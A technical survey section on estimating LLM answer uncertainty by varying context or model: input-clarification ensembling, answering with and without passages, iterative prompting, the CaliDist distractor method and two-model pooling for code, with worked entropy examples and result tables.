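| *Lost in the Noise* | Question answering, reasoning and tool use | Irrelevant documents, chats and hard negatives | — | Average only | — | — | — |

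## Can changing the context or the model expose an error that resampling hides?

Resampling keeps the prompt and the model fixed. Changing either one can expose an error that every sample repeats, if the answer changes as a result. Researchers have tried several versions of this idea, mostly on prompts without distractors.

### The part of the entropy that resampling misses

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, add several different pieces of text C to the same question and pool the model's answers Y. The entropy of the pooled answers splits exactly into two parts:

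H(Y) = average of H(Y | C) + I(Y; C)

H(Y | C) is the entropy of the answer within each context, averaged over contexts. I(Y; C) is the *mutual information* between answer and context, which measures how much the answer depends on which context the model read. It is zero if every context produces the same distribution of answers.

Hou and colleagues wanted to detect ambiguous questions such as "Who is the president of this country?", so each text they add resolves the ambiguity differently. But the identity holds for any added text, including a distractor. Resampling a single prompt estimates the entropy within that context but does not measure the mutual information.

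The Jessica example shows how much this can leave out. Here 4 replaces 12 as an unlikely wrong answer on the clean prompt, so that both cases have the same three answers. On the clean prompt, 24 has a probability of 0.90, and 4 and 26 have 0.05 each. After the concentrated shift, 4 has 0.90, and 24 and 26 have 0.05 each. Mixing the two distributions equally gives 0.475 for 24, 0.475 for 4 and 0.05 for 26.

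The mixture has an entropy of 0.86 nats. The entropy within each context is 0.39, so the mutual information is 0.46 (figures are rounded). Resampling therefore misses more than half of the total. Mixing the clean prompt with the scattered shift gives a total of 1.03, of which 0.86 is within-context entropy and only 0.17 is mutual information. So mutual information is larger for the concentrated error, which resampling can't detect.

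However, rephrasing the question may reveal nothing if every version still contains the distractor. Mutual information also can't show which context is misleading. It would still be 0.46 if the extra sentence had corrected a mistake instead of causing one.

### Answering with and without the passage

The most direct way to vary the context is to ask the question with and without a retrieved passage. If the answer changes, the passage may have misled the model, or it may have supplied a fact the model didn't know, which is the purpose of retrieval.

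Suppose a search system adds a passage to each of 1,000 questions. The passage corrects a wrong answer 300 times and turns a right answer into a wrong one 50 times. A check that flags every changed answer catches all 50 new errors but also flags the 300 corrections, so only 14% of the flagged answers are wrong. The check works better if the model already answers most questions correctly without the passages, but then there is less reason to retrieve them.

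*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu et al., 2025) shows how much a relevant passage can matter. Llama-3.1-8B was given questions from Natural Questions, each with five passages. It answered 56.7% correctly when the five included a relevant passage and 12.8% when all five were irrelevant. Many of the irrelevant passages were chosen to distract, so the 12.8% doesn't measure how well the model answers without passages.

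They mention the with-and-without comparison as one way to measure how distracting a passage is, but they chose another. They told the model to abstain if the passage didn't contain the answer, then measured

Distracting effect = 1 − P(model abstains)

Computing this score takes one pass through the model and no generated text. But a useful passage would also score close to 1, because the model is right to answer from it. Amiraz and colleagues avoided this problem by first removing every passage that contained or implied the reference answer. This filtering works for building a test set, but a deployed system can't do it because it doesn't have the reference answer.

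Removing one sentence at a time from a math problem has the same difficulty. A distracted model might change its answer from 4 to 24 without the sentence about Claire's father, but it would probably also change its answer without the sentence giving Claire's age, which the solution needs.

### Iterative prompting

Another option is to add the model's own answers to the prompt. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed this method, *iterative prompting*, in 2024, and *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) describes the procedure and adapts it to code. The model first answers the question several times, and software groups the answers by meaning. The software then appends each answer to the original prompt and queries the model again. If the model has learned the answer, adding an earlier response to the prompt shouldn't change its next one.

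The score is the mutual information between the first answer i and the second answer t:

I = Σᵢ Σₜ p(i) · p(t | i) · ln( p(t | i) / p(t) )

Here p(t | i) is the probability of giving t after seeing i, and p(t) is its average over all the first answers. Suppose a model answers 24 half the time and 4 half the time. If the second answer is split evenly regardless of the first, the score is 0. The model still gives both answers, but the text in its prompt isn't the cause, as might happen with an ambiguous question. If the second answer always repeats the first, the score is ln 2, or 0.69, and the model is adopting whatever the prompt suggests.

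This separates two kinds of disagreement, but it can't detect an error that every sample repeats. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the first answer, so when all the first answers agree, that entropy and the score are both 0. In one example from the code paper, three programs from GPT-3.5 all behave the same way. Semantic entropy and mutual information are both exactly 0, which the paper interprets as a sign that the programs are probably correct. After the concentrated shift in the Jessica example, the score could be at most 0.39, the same limit as on the clean prompt.

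The method also did worse than semantic entropy on code. On easy programming problems, its correlation with the share of tests that GPT-3.5's programs passed was −0.22, compared with −0.56 for semantic entropy, where −1 would be ideal. These results need some caution because a second worked example in the paper reports a mutual information of 2.18 for three groups of programs, when the maximum for three groups is ln 3, or 1.10.

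### Adding distractors on purpose

Iterative prompting fails on repeated errors because its prompts contain only answers that the model produced itself. *CaliDist* (ICML 2026) supplies other answers. After the model picks one of several possible labels, the software adds a distractor in favour of each of the other labels and records whether the model's answer and confidence change.

Distractors come in three styles. An *assertion* is a statement that another label is right, often citing an authority, as in "Wikipedia claims that the answer is [label]". A *probe* is only a question about whether the answer could be the other label. *Sample corruption* changes the material itself. For example, when the task is to judge how two sentences are related, the software might add a remark to the second sentence that it contradicts the first.

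For k distractors, the method computes two measures of instability:

μ = (1/k) Σⱼ 1(yⱼ ≠ y) · pⱼ

δ = | p − (1/k) Σⱼ pⱼ |

Here y and p are the original answer and its confidence, and yⱼ and pⱼ are the answer and confidence after distractor j. So μ is the share of changed answers, weighted by the model's confidence in the new ones, and δ is the shift in average confidence. The two combine into a reliability score, λ = (1 − μ) / δ, which the method rescales to run from 0 to 10. The final confidence is

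p / (1 + e^(−β(λ − α)))

The researchers chose α and β for each task using 200 labelled examples. Their illustrations skip the rescaling, set α to 2 and β to 1, and start with a model whose confidence is 0.9. If the model nearly always changes its answer (μ = 0.95, δ = 0.05), its adjusted confidence is 0.24. If it mostly keeps its answer but its confidence falls to 0.4 under distraction (μ = 0.1, δ = 0.5), its adjusted confidence is 0.41. If neither its answer nor its confidence changes much, the adjusted confidence stays near 0.9.

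The seven benchmarks were all classification or multiple-choice tasks, covering relations between sentences, paraphrases, common sense, question topics and algebra. According to the abstract, *CaliDist* cut the average expected calibration error across six models from 23% to 7%. The table gives each model's error when confidence came from token probabilities and the distractors were assertions. Agreement was calculated from 15 samples. The figures for the last two models cover only three of the benchmarks.

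| Model | Original confidence | Sampling agreement | CaliDist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.2% | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.3% | 26.1% | 3.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16.2% | 16.0% | 4.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 35.1% | 34.3% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6% | 19.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5% | 17.5% | 4.3% |

Much of this improvement could come from lowering every confidence score by a similar amount, since CaliDist learned from labelled examples and the agreement baseline didn't. Gemma-3-4B was nearly always certain of its answers on MSciNLI, a set of scientific sentence pairs, but judging by its scores, it was right only about 46% of the time. Assertions cut its calibration error from 53.9% to 2.6%. But giving every answer a confidence of 46% would produce a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of about 0.248 (0.46 × 0.54), slightly better than CaliDist's 0.253. Temperature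 scaling, which also learns from labelled examples, left the calibration error at 52.6%. A high enough temperature would have lowered the model's confidence much further, so the researchers probably didn't fit this baseline well.

AUROC is better evidence, because scaling every score by the same factor can't change it. On four benchmarks, CaliDist raised Qwen3-8B's AUROC from 0.54–0.70 to 0.64–0.78. Agreement over 15 samples scored only 0.51–0.53 on the same benchmarks, so resampling separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. Adding distractors therefore exposed some errors that resampling hid.

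One reason may be that some of these "distractors" are true. If the model's original label is wrong, one of the other labels must be right, so at least one added statement supports the right answer. On the paraphrase task, which has only two labels, every distractor added after a wrong answer supports the right one. A model may give up a wrong answer for the right one more readily than the reverse.

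Results were weaker when the models stated their confidence in words. GPT-4o-mini's average calibration error went from 11.9% to between 10.9% and 12.2%, depending on the distractor style, and Gemini 2.0 Flash also barely improved.

### Limits of adding distractors

CaliDist measures how a model responds to a new distractor, not whether the prompt already contains one. Suppose a false passage has convinced a model that Sydney is Australia's capital. One of the statements CaliDist adds would support Canberra. The model might switch, since adding a correct passage in MisleadQA restored many of the answers that a false passage had changed. But it might also reject every alternative because the false passage supports Sydney, and CaliDist would then treat its answer as reliable. The researchers didn't test prompts like this.

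Open-ended questions also have no list of labels to draw on. In an appendix, the researchers tried assertions on GSM8K with two models, using numbers in the range of the model's original answer. In the Jessica example, numbers close to 4 wouldn't include 24, so the assertions might never include the right answer.

The GSM8K results were mixed. For Llama-3.1-8B, CaliDist had a slightly lower calibration error than agreement (5.5% against 6.1%) but a much worse Brier score (0.141 against 0.078). Llama was right on about 83% of the problems, so a constant confidence of 83% would also have had a Brier score of about 0.14. The distractors apparently did little to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. For Qwen3-8B, the Brier scores were 0.072 for CaliDist and 0.069 for agreement. Part of agreement's advantage may come from voting, which can make the answers more accurate.

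The method also needs a model that distractors can sway. A model that never changes its answer or confidence would look equally reliable on every question. The open models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers did not determine whether larger ones would ignore the added statements.

### Comparing two models

A second model can disagree with the first even when each is perfectly consistent. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, pool programs from two models and compute semantic entropy over the pool, counting programs as equivalent if they give the same outputs on a set of test inputs. The same identity applies, with the model in place of the context:

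Pooled entropy = average entropy within each model + disagreement between models

If one model had the clean distribution in the Jessica example and another had the concentrated one, the disagreement would again be 0.46.

Wei and colleagues first checked whether models share their errors on easy problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. They sampled six programs per problem and looked at problems where at least three were wrong. When all six programs came from one model, at least five shared the same wrong behaviour on 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When three programs came from each model, the figure was 6%. Any five matching programs then had to include at least two from each model, so these two models rarely made the same mistake.

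The main experiments compared 12 programs from one model with six from each of two models. The table shows the share of correct programs a system could accept while letting through only 5% of incorrect ones.

| Main model | Second model | Main model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B | 39.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3-8B | 18.0% | 48.9% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 40.5% | 60.4% |

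Pooling helped in all three cases without extra samples. In a separate comparison based on correlation with correctness, the gains were larger for models from different families. Adding Qwen3-Coder-30B to gpt-oss-20B changed the correlation from −0.60 to −0.71, while adding Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-14B changed it only from −0.69 to −0.70. Adding gpt-oss-20B to gpt-oss-120B didn't improve it.

The choice of partner model can also exaggerate the benefit of adding a second model. Adding GLM4-9B moved Qwen3-8B's correlation from −0.67 to −0.74, but GLM4-9B already had a correlation of −0.74 for its own programs.

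### How often do models share wrong answers?

Two models are unlikely to write the same faulty program because a program can go wrong in many ways, but a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Each model answered every question five times, giving 25 pairs of answers per question for any two models. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, they measured how often both models gave the same wrong answer.

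On GPQA-Diamond, this rate ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four pairs of models picked to illustrate the spread. A low rate doesn't always mean that one model will expose the other's errors. Suppose a strong model is wrong on 5% of questions, and a weaker one is wrong on 50%, giving the same wrong answer on every question the strong model misses. The rate is only 10%, but the weaker model would never expose the strong model's mistakes.

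Tieman and Markou also corrected for chance, using how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong option. The average overlap in errors across the ten benchmarks was still above chance. Part of this excess may come from hard questions that most models get wrong, because the correction assumes that whether one model gets a question wrong is independent of whether another does.

Tieman and Markou then looked for a way to predict which models share errors. They compressed the models' responses to unrelated open-ended prompts and measured how much structure the texts had in common, after adjusting for the mix of characters. Model pairs with the most similar responses by this measure had a corrected overlap of 0.167, compared with 0.086 for the least similar pairs. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference (0.141 and 0.139). The compression measure could help a developer choose a second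 model, although they didn't test whether choosing dissimilar models improves error detection.

### When both models read the same distractor

These studies measure errors that come from the models themselves. Two models with different training may have learned different misconceptions, but both receive the same distractor if it is in the prompt. In Dietrich and List's terms, the added model is a different juror given the same evidence.

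As with the cross-model probe, a shared false passage could lead both models to the same error. If each model independently followed the passage 75% of the time, the average in MisleadQA, disagreement between them would expose only a quarter of the first model's errors.

The models' responses probably aren't independent, either. Amiraz and colleagues measured the distracting effect of the same passages on seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found very high rank correlations between the models. They conclude that the effect depends much more on the passage than on the model.

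But a rank correlation compares only the order of the passages, so it can be high even when some models are more easily misled than others. In one of their examples, the question is which film features the song "On the Road Again". The answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*, but the distracting passage discusses a supposed misconception that the song came from *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The three smallest models each had a probability of at least 0.97 of answering from this passage instead of abstaining. The probability was between 0.31 and 0.44 for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B.

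A larger second model might therefore disagree with a small one precisely when a distractor has misled the small one. But distractors can mislead large models too. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 75.2% when Amiraz and colleagues put a highly distracting passage next to the correct one. The other six models lost 7 to 12 points.

Disagreement would be more informative if the two models read different passages, because one false passage could then mislead only one of them. But this would bring back the difficulty of the with-and-without comparison, since one model might disagree only because it lacked the useful passage.

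### How many model calls each approach needs

The table compares the number of times each approach calls a model for one question.

| Approach | Calls | How the total arises |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling one prompt | 10 to 15 | Typical numbers of samples for semantic entropy and agreement |
| With and without a passage | 2 | One greedy answer each; 20 calls with ten samples each |
| Iterative prompting | At least 10 | Five answers and a follow-up to each |
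| CaliDist, four labels | 4 or 7 | The original answer, plus one or two distractors for each other label |
| CaliDist, ten labels | 10 or 19 | As above |
| Two models | 12 | Six samples from each |

The CaliDist paper reports three passes for a four-label task, not counting the pass that produces the original answer. It also says the method takes less compute than 15 samples, which is true with one distractor per label. But the main results for assertions used two per label, which takes 19 calls on the ten-label topic task. Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error on MSciNLI was 8.0% with one distractor per label and 5.8% with two.

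Calls also differ in price, especially when the second model is much larger. To reduce this cost, Wei and colleagues start with two cheaper models and move to a stronger one only if too many programs fail the public tests or the remaining programs disagree. With Qwen3-Coder-485B as the stronger model, their method solved 86.1% of the problems and needed 65% less computation than a method that used the large model throughout, which solved 87.7%. But on a question with a distractor and no tests to run, the two cheaper models could agree on the distractor's answer, and the system would never call the stronger one.
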